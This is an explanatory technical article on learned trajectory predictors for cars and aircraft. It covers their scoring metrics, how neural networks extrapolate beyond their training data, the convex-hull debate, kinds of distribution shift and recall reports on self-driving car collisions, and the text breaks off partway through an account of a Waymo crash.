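# Training-data coverage and extrapolation failure in learned trajectory prediction

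## What a learned trajectory predictor does and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction estimates where moving things (cars, aircraft, cyclists, pedestrians) will be over the next few seconds or minutes, based on their recent motion. Self-driving vehicles depend on it to choose a path through traffic, and researchers are developing it for air traffic control and airport ground traffic. The simplest methods extend an object's current motion with a formula from physics. Many current methods use a learned predictor, which is a model, usually a neural network, fitted to large collections of recorded motion. It takes recent positions and a map and outputs a set of likely future positions. It can anticipate a turn at a junction that no simple formula would predict. However, it learns to do this from the recordings, and the site where it is used may have speeds, layouts or combinations of behaviour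 that the recordings lack.

### The task

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formal definition of trajectory prediction. A scene consists of the tracks of all observed agents (road users, aircraft or other moving parties), a map of lanes and their connections, and a list of target agents whose futures are to be predicted. The last observed instant divides each track into a history and a future. The predictor receives the histories, the map and the list, and estimates the targets' futures. Because the scene is a recording, these estimates can be compared with the true futures.

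The lengths of the history and the forecast depend on the dataset. Argoverse 2, a collection of driving scenes from six US cities, has five seconds of history and six of future. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) uses about two minutes of each for aircraft near San Francisco, because pilots said that two minutes ahead is the useful horizon.

An agent's past trajectory is usually consistent with several futures. For example, an aircraft on a standard arrival route may turn left or carry on, depending on a runway assignment that a model cannot infer from the aircraft's past positions. Road benchmarks therefore require a small set of predicted trajectories per agent, typically six, each with a confidence score, as Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) explain in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*.

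### One forecast, step by step

Suppose one aircraft is taxiing towards a runway while another is about to land on it. The network in *Amelia* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2024) takes ten seconds of each aircraft's positions and headings, sampled once per second, and forecasts the next fifty seconds.

The program first picks one agent and expresses all coordinates relative to that agent's position and heading at the last observed second, so that the same manoeuvre produces similar numbers anywhere on the airfield. A small network then turns each reading into a list of 256 numbers and adds a code for when it was taken. Another does the same for the hundred map points nearest to each agent, which carry labels such as runway, taxiway or hold line (the line where an aircraft must stop before it enters a runway).

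The network then applies attention, an operation that updates each list of numbers with a weighted mix of others, using weights that the network computes from their contents. It applies attention along time within each track, then between agents, then from agents to map points, and repeats the cycle three times. The step between agents lets the landing aircraft change the forecast for the taxiing one, and the map step adds information about the hold line.

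The last stage, the decoder, produces four possible futures for each agent. Each future has a probability, and the four probabilities add up to one. Each also gives an average position and a spread for every coming second. For example, the taxiing aircraft might stop at the hold line in one future and roll onto the runway in another.

### What training minimises

Everything in this chain depends on parameters, about 90 million of them in the airport network, and training sets their values. It does so by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the forecasts fit what happened:

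minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ L( f_θ(sᵢ), yᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the i-th of N recorded scenes, yᵢ its true future, f_θ the network with parameters θ, and L the loss on one scene. The airport network's loss has two parts. The first is small when the forecast puts high probability density on the positions the aircraft took. The second trains the network to give more probability to whichever of its four predicted futures came closest to the true one. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) used a simpler loss, the average distance between the forecast and true positions.

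In both cases the sum runs only over recorded scenes. Two networks that agree on all N scenes therefore have the same loss, even if, on a sharper bend absent from the recordings, one predicts a path that follows the road and the other predicts a path that leaves it.

A network also contains no physics by default. In a preliminary run, Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their network only positions as input, and it did not learn to use velocity. Its average error was 12.3 m, compared with 4.3 m from extending the current motion. They had to add the displacement between successive positions as an input.

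A predictor can also have a respectable average despite doing poorly on scenes that are rare in the data, such as turns. Of the 24,984 Argoverse 2 scenes on which Gadzhiev and Morochko tested, 18,518 showed nearly straight motion and 3,213 showed turns. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) reports the same predominance of straight tracks across driving datasets and points out that the rare kinds may be more safety-critical.

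A site's operating envelope is the full range of conditions and motions that the predictor could encounter there, including their possible combinations. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs the predictor receives in use.

### Measuring the error

The two commonest scores are distances in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the actual position, averaged over all steps of the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. With p̂ₜ for the predicted position at step t, pₜ for the actual one and T steps in all:

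ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

In a hypothetical example, a van has been travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The model predicts that it will continue straight, but after the first second the van slows slightly and bears left onto a slip road.

| Second | Predicted position (m) | Actual position (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (20, 0) | (17, 4) | 5 |
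| 3 | (30, 0) | (24, 8) | 10 |
| 4 | (40, 0) | (31, 12) | 15 |

The ADE is (0 + 5 + 10 + 15) / 4 = 7.5 m and the FDE is 15 m.

Miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast ends close enough to the true end point. It doesn't measure how large the misses are. Argoverse 2 defines "close enough" as a circle of 2 m radius, while the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, another large driving collection, uses a rectangle whose size depends on the agent's speed, so their miss rates are not comparable. Collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within a set distance of the path another agent actually took.

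A predictor can score better than another on one of these measures and worse on a second. In 2026 tests on Waymo scenes, Navarro and colleagues compared Wayformer, a large predictor that uses the map and the neighbouring agents, with a small network that had only the agent's own track. On an ordinary random split, Wayformer's final error for the best of six forecasts was 2.3 m, against 10.7 m for the small network. But Wayformer's collision rate was higher, at 6.1% against 4.6%.

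### Why the best of six can flatter

When a predictor outputs several possible futures, researchers usually score only the one closest to the path actually taken. They report minADE and minFDE, the smallest ADE and the smallest FDE in the set. Scoring only the closest forecast is reasonable, because a left turn may have been a sensible forecast even if the driver went right. But selecting that forecast requires the true path, which is not available to a vehicle on the road when it has to act.

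Suppose the predictor in the van example gives the straight forecast a probability of 70%, and one of the other five, at 2%, follows the slip road and ends 1 m from the van's actual position. The minFDE is then 1 m and the case does not count as a miss, even though the most probable forecast was 15 m out. Some benchmarks add a penalty of (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability of the closest forecast. The score here would be 1 + 0.98² = 1.96, compared with 1.09 if the slip-road forecast had been given the 70%. The penalty is never more than 1 and does not depend on how far out the most probable forecast was.

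Spreading out a predictor's forecasts can improve its score even if the spread is random. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) showed this in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. They took a forecast that sends each pedestrian straight on, turned it by random angles to make twenty versions, and scored only the best one. Average final error fell from 0.83 m to 0.56 m, lower than that of two neural networks scored in the same way, although the angles contained no information about the pedestrians.

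Petit and colleagues point out that an aircraft trajectory predictor with one accurate sample and the rest scattered at random gets the same minADE as one whose samples all lie close to the truth, but only the second is useful for detecting conflicts. They therefore also report the likelihood of the true position under the whole set of samples, which falls steeply when a confident forecast is wrong.

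For scenes with several agents, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes scores that select the best forecast separately for each agent from scores that select one joint forecast for the whole scene. With separate selection, a predictor can score well on two cars at a narrow bridge using a different forecast for each, even if no single forecast had the right car giving way.

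The probabilities are often poor because of how the predictor is trained. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, examined the common winner-take-all method, which for each recorded scene adjusts only the forecast closest to the recorded path. This keeps the forecasts from all collapsing into one, but it also tends to split a single intention, such as driving straight on, into many near-duplicates that share its probability. A less likely manoeuvre that isn't split can then rank highest. In a toy problem with three true clusters, the three most probable forecasts missed one. Merging near-duplicates after training improved the ranking.

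Developers also tune predictors to whichever score their benchmark uses, so a predictor's leaderboard rank depends partly on that tuning. Knoche and colleagues found that training for minFDE produces tightly bunched forecasts, which score badly on measures that reward spread, while methods that spread the forecasts out usually worsen minFDE.

### The constant-velocity comparison

The straight forecast for the van uses the simplest physical model, constant velocity. The model takes an object's last observed position p and velocity v and predicts that after h seconds the object will be at p + h·v. It needs no training data or map.

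Schöller and colleagues compared constant-velocity prediction with neural networks on 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, training each network on four scenes and testing it on the fifth. Among methods that give a single forecast, constant velocity had the lowest average error, 0.39 m over 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.44 m for the best network. The gap was widest in the Hotel scene, where the error was 1.59 m for a plain network and 0.27 m for constant velocity. People at Hotel mostly walked up and down the picture, unlike those in the other four scenes, who mostly walked across it. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned the usual walking directions of their training scenes.

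Learned predictors have since improved, and they are better suited to vehicles than to pedestrians. On the Argoverse 2 test scenes, Gadzhiev and Morochko measured an ADE of 4.40 m and a final error of 11.62 m for constant velocity, compared with 3.11 m and 8.25 m for a small network without a map. Constant velocity was still more accurate for pedestrians.

The constant-velocity model is a useful baseline because it has no training data, so gaps in coverage can't affect it. It fails on bends and under braking in the same way at every site. If a learned predictor does worse than constant velocity at some location, its training has made its predictions worse there. Feng and colleagues grade the difficulty of scenes with a close relative, the Kalman filter (a standard tracking method that smooths noisy positions before extending the motion). They treat a scene as harder when the filter's final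 error is larger.

### From forecast to action

In a self-driving vehicle, the forecasts go to a planner, the software that computes the vehicle's own path, including when to brake, accelerate or change lane. An aircraft warning system would use them to estimate how likely two aircraft are to come too close, and alert a controller or pilot when the risk is high.

For either use, where an error falls matters more than its size. If a car 60 m ahead turns out to be 3 m further along its lane than forecast, the planner has no reason to act differently. A sideways error of 3 m gives the same ADE, but it can put an oncoming car in the vehicle's own lane, or an aircraft's wing over a runway edge. Superfluous forecasts also cause problems. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) describes a person walking along the pavement for whom one improbable forecast shows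 a step into the road, which forces the vehicle to react unnecessarily.

Simulation results confirm that displacement error is a weak guide to driving quality. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran predictors with a planner through 9,059 recorded scenes and rated the resulting driving for safety, comfort and efficiency. Lower error went with slightly worse driving (correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 in magnitude). The comparison is across scenes, so part of this may come from fast open roads, where errors in metres are large and driving is easy.

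Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, also found no strong link between prediction error on recordings and driving performance. They attributed most of the discrepancy to recorded drivers being unable to respond to what the vehicle does. Errors measured in an interactive simulator, with the predictor in control, tracked driving performance much better. Computation speed also affected the results. With the simulator running in real time, constant velocity gave better driving (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than LaneGCN, a network that uses the map (0.64), but the gap nearly closed when the simulation ran thirty times slower. Counting errors only for agents that could affect the vehicle's plan also modestly improved the match with driving performance.

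## What a network outputs beyond its training range

A network is trained on recorded scenes, and its training range is the region of input space that those scenes cover. Extrapolation means producing an output for an input outside that range. The network applies the same operations to every input, and nothing in the output shows whether the training data support it. The size of the extrapolation error depends on the network's internal units, the form of its inputs and the shape of the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

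### Three meanings of "outside the data"

The simplest boundary for the training range is a box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each feature. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) count an input as outside if at least one of its features falls beyond these limits.

The convex hull is a tighter boundary that always fits inside the box. It is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. An input lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition.

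Another approach is to measure the distance from the input to the nearest training point. The distance has no natural cutoff, so someone has to choose a threshold. They also have to decide how many metres per second count the same as one degree of turn.

The definitions can give different results even with two features. Suppose the recordings show only three kinds of motion: driving straight at 5 m/s, driving straight at 20 m/s, and turning at 20 degrees per second while travelling at 5 m/s. The distances below use the difference in each feature divided by that feature's range in the data (15 m/s for speed and 20 degrees per second for turn rate).

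| New input | Inside the box? | Inside the hull? | Distance to nearest recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s, turning at 18° per second | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| 12 m/s, turning at 9° per second | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| 21 m/s, straight | No | No | 0.07 |

The fast, sharp turn passes the box test because its speed and turn rate are each within the recorded limits, although no recording combines them. The moderate turn passes both tests but lies in a gap in the data, nearly ten times as far from its nearest recording as the vehicle at 21 m/s is. That vehicle fails both tests, but it differs from a recorded one by only 1 m/s, so a forecast for it is unlikely to be far wrong unless drivers behave very differently just above 20 m/s.

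### A network trained on speeds up to 15 m/s

In an idealised example, a vehicle brakes at a constant 5 m/s² from speed v and stops after v²/10 metres. Suppose a network learns this relationship from vehicles travelling at up to 15 m/s and is then used at a site where some vehicles travel at 25 m/s.

Many networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is flat, then bends once and rises in a straight line. A network adds up many such graphs. Three units already give a fair approximation of the stopping distance:

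f(v) = 0.5 · max(0, v) + max(0, v − 5) + max(0, v − 10)

The network's predicted stopping distance is exact at 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s and at most 0.63 m off between those speeds. Its slope starts at 0.5, then rises to 1.5 at 5 m/s and to 2.5 at 10 m/s, where it stays because there are no further bends. At 25 m/s the network predicts 47.5 m, while the true stopping distance is 62.5 m.

More units and more recordings would improve the fit below 15 m/s. In the ideal case the last straight piece has the same slope as the true curve at the edge, which is 3. The network then gives 22.5 + 3 × 10 = 52.5 m at 25 m/s. So even a perfect fit within the range leaves an error of 10 m. For any higher speed, the shortfall of this straight continuation is

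v²/10 − [22.5 + 3(v − 15)] = (v − 15)²/10

which is 2.5 m at 20 m/s, 10 m at 25 m/s and 22.5 m at 30 m/s.

The network underestimates stopping distance because the true distance curves upwards with speed, while the network's forecast continues in a straight line below that curve. Underestimating the distance is more dangerous than overestimating it. If a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s starts to brake 55 m before a stop line, the network predicts that it will stop 2.5 m before the line. It actually stops 7.5 m past the line, in the junction, where a planner relying on the forecast may have sent its own vehicle.

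For a quantity that levels off, the error has the opposite sign. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes a ReLU network trained on two years of soil settlement, a process that slows down over time. It predicted roughly 290 mm of settlement for year 10, which was 190 mm too much. An engineer who knows which way a quantity curves can therefore often predict the sign of the error.

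Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how additional training data change such a network. They fitted networks of fixed size to x² between −3 and 3. With 150 training points instead of 5, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the bends. The training error does not depend on the network's output beyond the last training point, so reducing that error does not require a bend there.

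### What the ReLU theorems assume

Any ReLU network has a finite number of units, so its output must become straight eventually. That alone doesn't settle how far from the data this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about the speed. Starting at the origin and moving in any fixed direction u, the slope of the output approaches a constant:

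[f((t + h)u) − f(tu)] / h → β_u as t → ∞

Here t is the distance from the origin in units of u, h is any further step, and β_u is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from β_u shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof covers networks with two layers of weights, trained to minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealisation, the network is infinitely wide, its random starting values have a particular scale, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

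Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, with two or four layers, on four simple non-linear functions. They used more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and examined each trained network's output along 5,000 random directions outward from the edge of its data. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the output. They conclude that the output usually becomes straight immediately outside the data. However, each line extended to about ten times the size of the training range, so a curve just past the edge would barely affect the fit. Data from a site whose vehicles are slightly faster than the recorded ones would fall in the region just past the edge.

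Their other main theorem gives conditions under which extrapolation succeeds. It makes the same assumptions about the network, and also assumes that the true relationship is linear, of the form β · x, and that the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. As the number of training examples approaches infinity, the network's output converges to the true relationship at any distance from the data.

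When Xu and colleagues left some directions out of the training data, by holding one feature constant or allowing it only positive or only negative values, errors outside the data became much larger even though the true relationship was still linear. Motion recordings often have such gaps. If every recording comes from roads with the same speed limit, for example, training does not determine how the network will respond to a different limit.

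In contrast to the x² result, Rocha and colleagues found that a ReLU network extrapolated |x| with essentially no error. The function consists of two straight pieces, and the training range included the corner where they meet. If a corner lies outside the training data, the network can't learn where it is. The same would apply to drivers who follow one rule up to a certain speed and a different rule above it.

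Trajectory predictors usually have more layers than these theorems cover, and they also use attention, normalisation (rescaling of the numbers inside the network) and different training losses. The theorems explain a general tendency but can't be used to predict the error at a particular site.

### Giving the network a straighter target

Whether a straight continuation is wrong depends on how the developer sets up the problem. The airport network uses coordinates relative to the vehicle, which remove the vehicle's absolute location from the input but not its speed, so 25 m/s is still outside the training range.

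Predicting stopping distance divided by initial speed, instead of the distance itself, helps a network extrapolate. At a constant deceleration of 5 m/s², this ratio is v/10 seconds, which is linear in the initial speed v. A network that learns this line up to 15 m/s and continues it predicts 2.5 seconds at 25 m/s. Multiplying by the speed gives the correct distance, 62.5 m, even though the input is just as far outside the training data.

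Another option is to combine the network with a built-in motion model. The network estimates the deceleration a, and the formula v²/(2a) converts it to a stopping distance. In this example the deceleration is 5 m/s² in every recording, so the network only has to keep giving the same value at higher speeds. But if a wet surface limits the actual deceleration to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 78.1 m to stop, and the combined system again gives 62.5 m unless the network's estimate reflects the lower deceleration.

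*Combining Learned and Analytical Models for Predicting Action Effects from Sensory Data* (2017) compares two ways of predicting how objects move when pushed across a table. One, a pure network, predicted the motion directly from images. The other, a hybrid, used a network to extract quantities from the image and a physics formula to calculate the motion. All training pushes were at 20 mm/s. With 190,000 training examples, the pure network was slightly more accurate at that speed. Its error in predicted translation was 17.4% of the average movement, compared with 19.3% for the hybrid.

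At test speeds of up to 150 mm/s, the hybrid became more accurate than the pure network. The pure network's error in predicted rotation rose to more than 88% of the error from predicting no movement, while the hybrid stayed close to the formula. The paper attributes the difference to the pure network's layers, which essentially add weighted inputs. Predicting motion requires multiplying by push speed, so the network could only memorise magnitudes. The formula also became less accurate above 50 mm/s because it assumes that an object stops when the push ends, and faster pushes left objects sliding.

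Supplying the non-linear part as an input can have a similar effect. For bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues calculated the term for mass and distance in advance and gave it to the network, which then had only linear steps to learn. This reduced its errors for masses and distances outside the training range.

Some vehicle predictors, such as those in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) and *TPK* (2025), include a motion model at the output. In *TPK*, this model guarantees that every predicted path is physically feasible. A feasible path can still be wrong, for instance if the network predicts braking that does not happen.

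### Smooth units and flattening outputs

The Xu theorems concern ReLU, but many recent networks use GELU, which is standard in transformers (networks built around attention). A GELU unit multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its graph resembles ReLU with a rounded corner, approaching zero for large negative inputs and the straight line y = x for large positive ones.

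In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues reported that GELU networks usually don't flatten out on either side of their training data. They again fitted x² between −3 and 3, this time with 15 GELU networks of various sizes, and 14 continued in a straight line on both sides. This is because fitting a symmetrical curve normally takes units facing in both directions, so some units keep growing on each side. In the remaining network, the worst fit of its group, every unit faced the same way.

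One GELU network with 64 units had final slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, slightly shallower than the true slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the data. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000. Close to the data, between 3 and 6 on either side of zero, it followed the curve more closely than a ReLU network or a sigmoid network, whose output levels off.

Some other networks tend to move towards a constant output as inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this tendency in image and text networks across eight datasets. The constant was close to the best single answer a network could give across the training data if it had to ignore its input. The researchers traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed constants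 largely determined the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

Reverting to a constant is not necessarily cautious. If the training speeds in the stopping example are spread evenly from 0 to 15 m/s, the constant that minimises squared error is the average stopping distance, 7.5 m. A network that drifted towards this value at 25 m/s would be much less accurate than the straight continuation. Reverting works better when the network also predicts the spread of its output. Kang and colleagues found that this predicted spread grew as the inputs became less like the training data.

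Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by limiting their claim of divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, often in networks whose outputs are bounded probabilities. A trajectory predictor typically outputs unbounded positions but has high-dimensional inputs and normalised layers. Developers can't tell from either result which behaviour it will show, so they have to test it at the speeds and layouts in question.

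### High confidence far from the data

Straight-line growth also affects the probabilities that a network assigns. A classifier (a network that chooses among categories) usually computes a score f_k for each category k and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j)

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's probability for one category approaches 100% as the input moves infinitely far in almost any direction. The only condition is that no two categories have scores with identical slopes, and identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network. Each score eventually follows a straight line, so scores with different slopes keep moving apart, and softmax converts the widening gap into a probability near 100%.

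A trajectory predictor that uses softmax to assign probabilities to candidate futures can show the same effect. Suppose there are only two candidates, and at the edge of the training data the score for "stops at the line" is 0.5 higher than the score for "drives on". The probabilities are then 62% and 38%. If the gap grows to 5 farther from the data, they become 99.3% and 0.7%, although there is no additional evidence that the vehicle will stop.

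The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but speeds at a real site are bounded, so it does not show that confidence will be high at 25 m/s. It does mean that high confidence is not proof that an input is familiar. Hein and colleagues show that networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, instead assign almost equal probabilities to all categories far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that receives most of the probability when an input is far from the training data.

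### The dispute over the convex hull

So far, "outside the data" has mostly meant a speed above the highest recorded one. A predictor's full input has many more dimensions, and researchers disagree about whether the distinction between inside and outside is still useful with so many. Balestriero and colleagues argue that networks with high-dimensional inputs are practically always extrapolating. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that they mostly interpolate between training points.

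Balestriero and colleagues count an input as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, and they argue that in high dimensions new inputs almost never do. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. A ten-second track with two coordinates and a heading each second has 30 numbers, which gives a threshold of about 1,100 tracks. A scene with four such tracks has 120 numbers, which gives a threshold of about 10¹⁶ scenes. These figures are only rough guides, because real tracks do not fill a ball evenly.

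The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. In a ball with 100 dimensions, 63% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also says that a model of high-dimensional data has to extrapolate even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts that high-dimensional volume is concentrated near the surface.

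The disagreement starts with which number of dimensions matters for interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues argue that it is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even though images and tracks vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw size suggests. A curve has one intrinsic dimension, but if the smallest flat space containing it has a hundred, then by their measure interpolation needs as many samples as it would for hundred-dimensional data.

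In coordinates centred on the vehicle, all tracks at constant speed on a straight road lie on a single line, because each past position is the speed multiplied by a fixed time. A new track of this kind is inside the convex hull of the training tracks if its speed is between the slowest and fastest recorded. Turns take tracks off this line. Measurement noise adds a little variation in every dimension, enough to put nearly every new track outside the hull, even though the noise is unrelated to where the vehicle is going.

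Bonnasse-Gahot objects to measuring the hull in such a space at all. In one of his illustrations, two artificial neurons respond to a position on a line, each most strongly near its own preferred position. On the line, test positions between two training positions are inside the hull of the training data. When plotted by the activity of the two neurons, the positions form a curve, and every test position falls outside the hull, which is now the straight segment joining the two training positions.

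Inputs might be better organised in a network's internal layers, which could make test inputs more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data there. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on a standard image network with 512 numbers in its internal layer. When they kept 10 of these numbers at random, 90% to 95% of test images were in the hull, depending on the dataset. When they kept 30, at most 14% were. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was outside the hull even in a learned layer with 64 dimensions.

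Bonnasse-Gahot's result is consistent with these measurements because it concerns a compressed version of the last hidden layer. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on the layer's 128 numbers. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to reconstruct the layer without losing classification accuracy. In that smaller space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull, compared with about half when he used 16 numbers.

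Whether a point appears to lie within the convex hull of others depends on the compression. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded by others in the resulting two-dimensional pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot defends his compression by arguing that it retains what the classifier needs. That is a good argument for familiar images, but the compression might still discard the unusual feature of an unfamiliar one.

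Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to performance, since successful networks nearly always operate on inputs outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot reaches a similar practical conclusion by comparing test images inside and outside the hull in a 16-dimensional space. Distance to the nearest training image best predicted whether the network classified an image correctly, while being inside the hull had an unreliable effect. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, and images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly.

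Yousefzadeh's evidence comes from two image collections, and the test images had the same source as the training images. The furthest CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of the training images by only about a quarter of the hull's width. He distinguishes such moderate extrapolation from leaving the scope of the data altogether, as when a network trained on photographs receives a handwritten digit.

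### Choosing the space in which to measure coverage

Coverage is the share of a site's operating envelope that contains any data. The dispute suggests that a hull around the predictor's raw inputs would measure coverage poorly. Almost every new scene would fall outside the hull, including ordinary scenes from the training site, so the test could not distinguish those from a scene with a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s.

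A better starting point is a small set of physical quantities that affect the motion, such as speed, turn rate and the gap to the next vehicle. Recordings can fill a space with three or four dimensions, and an engineer can interpret an empty region in it. The box around the recorded data then shows missing values, the hull shows some missing combinations, and distance to the data or its density shows holes, so all of them can also be used to audit the data. A hull with a margin, like the one described in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), would accept a vehicle 1 m/s faster than any recorded one.

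The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the quantities. If surface wetness is left out, a car braking on a wet road is indistinguishable from one braking on a dry road, so data from dry roads alone appear to cover both.

Measuring distance in a learned layer avoids that choice, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs. Training shapes the layer to separate inputs that required different forecasts in the recordings. If every recorded road was dry, the network was not trained to separate wet roads from dry ones, and a wet road may appear close to the data. Kang and colleagues also measured weaker internal signals for unfamiliar inputs, so distance in a learned layer may not grow steadily with unfamiliarity. These distances are therefore better used as a second check, after the physical quantities.

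## Kinds of distribution shift, tested on real collisions

A site can differ from the training data in ways other than having speeds above any in the recordings. Forecasts can also fail when every speed and layout is familiar, and more recordings would fix only some of these failures. Several self-driving cars have crashed after a wrong forecast, and the official records often suggest a cause other than a situation missing from the training data.

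### Five kinds of mismatch

| Kind | Traffic example |
|---|---|
| Value beyond the recorded range | The recorded cars never exceed 15 m/s, and a car at the site drives at 25 m/s. |
| Rare value within the range | A handful of recorded cars make U-turns, and so does a car at the site. |
| New combination of familiar values | The recordings include cyclists and they include tunnels, but never a cyclist in a tunnel. |
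| Same inputs, different behaviour | Drivers in the recordings stop for people waiting at a crossing, and drivers at the site do not. |
| Shift caused by the system's own actions | A self-driving car brakes earlier than a person would, and the driver behind swerves around it. |

For an input x and the future y that followed it, the distribution of the training data has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

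p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes how likely each future is after that input. Values beyond the training range, rare values and new combinations are all differences in p(x), which statisticians call covariate shift. When the same inputs lead to different behaviour, p(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift.

Networks handle rare values poorly because these values barely affect the average loss. Suppose 50 of 100,000 recorded scenes contain a U-turn. Reducing the error on each of those by 10 m lowers the average by 0.005 m, while reducing the error on all the other scenes by just 1 cm lowers it by twice as much. If a network can't do both, improving the other scenes gives it a lower average error in training. Recording more U-turns, or giving the existing ones more weight, would help.

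A new combination is harder to notice because the training data covers each quantity separately. This is why the fast, sharp turn passed the box test.

Changed behaviour is even harder to handle. Suppose 90% of drivers in the recordings stop for a waiting pedestrian, but only 30% do at the site. A network that fits the recordings perfectly will predict a 90% chance of a stop in both places. The inputs are identical, so no measure of distance from the training data can reveal the problem. The developer needs recordings from the site, or an extra input that distinguishes the two places.

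Recordings of human drivers also don't show how people react to a self-driving car that drives differently from them. Once the car joins traffic, its braking and hesitation change how other drivers behave.

The same event can be a different kind of shift depending on the predictor's inputs. For example, a predictor trained only on dry roads may encounter a car braking on a wet road. If wetness is an input, its value is outside the training range. Otherwise, the predictor receives the same inputs as it would on a dry road, but the car behaves differently.

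### What a recall filing can establish

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a "Part 573" report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. For a self-driving fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, and the company has often installed it before filing.

These reports are the companies' own accounts. Waymo and Cruise both entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect after their 2023 collisions. A filing isn't always a full admission either. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it was filing partly in deference to NHTSA, which had suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public.

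None of the recall forms discussed below attributes a wrong forecast to missing training data. They also don't reveal how much of each prediction system was a trained network and how much was hand-written rules. At least three explanations are therefore possible for each collision:

- **Data gap:** the recordings contained too few similar situations for the network to learn from.
- **Design assumption:** engineers built in a rule about how road users move, and the rule did not hold.
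- **Lost perception:** the predictor received incomplete or wrong information about what was there.

A useful test is whether more recordings would have corrected the forecast with the rest of the software unchanged. It also helps to know how often the fleet had already encountered the situation and what the company changed afterwards.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still straddling the lanes. Both impacts were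 at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither car had a passenger.

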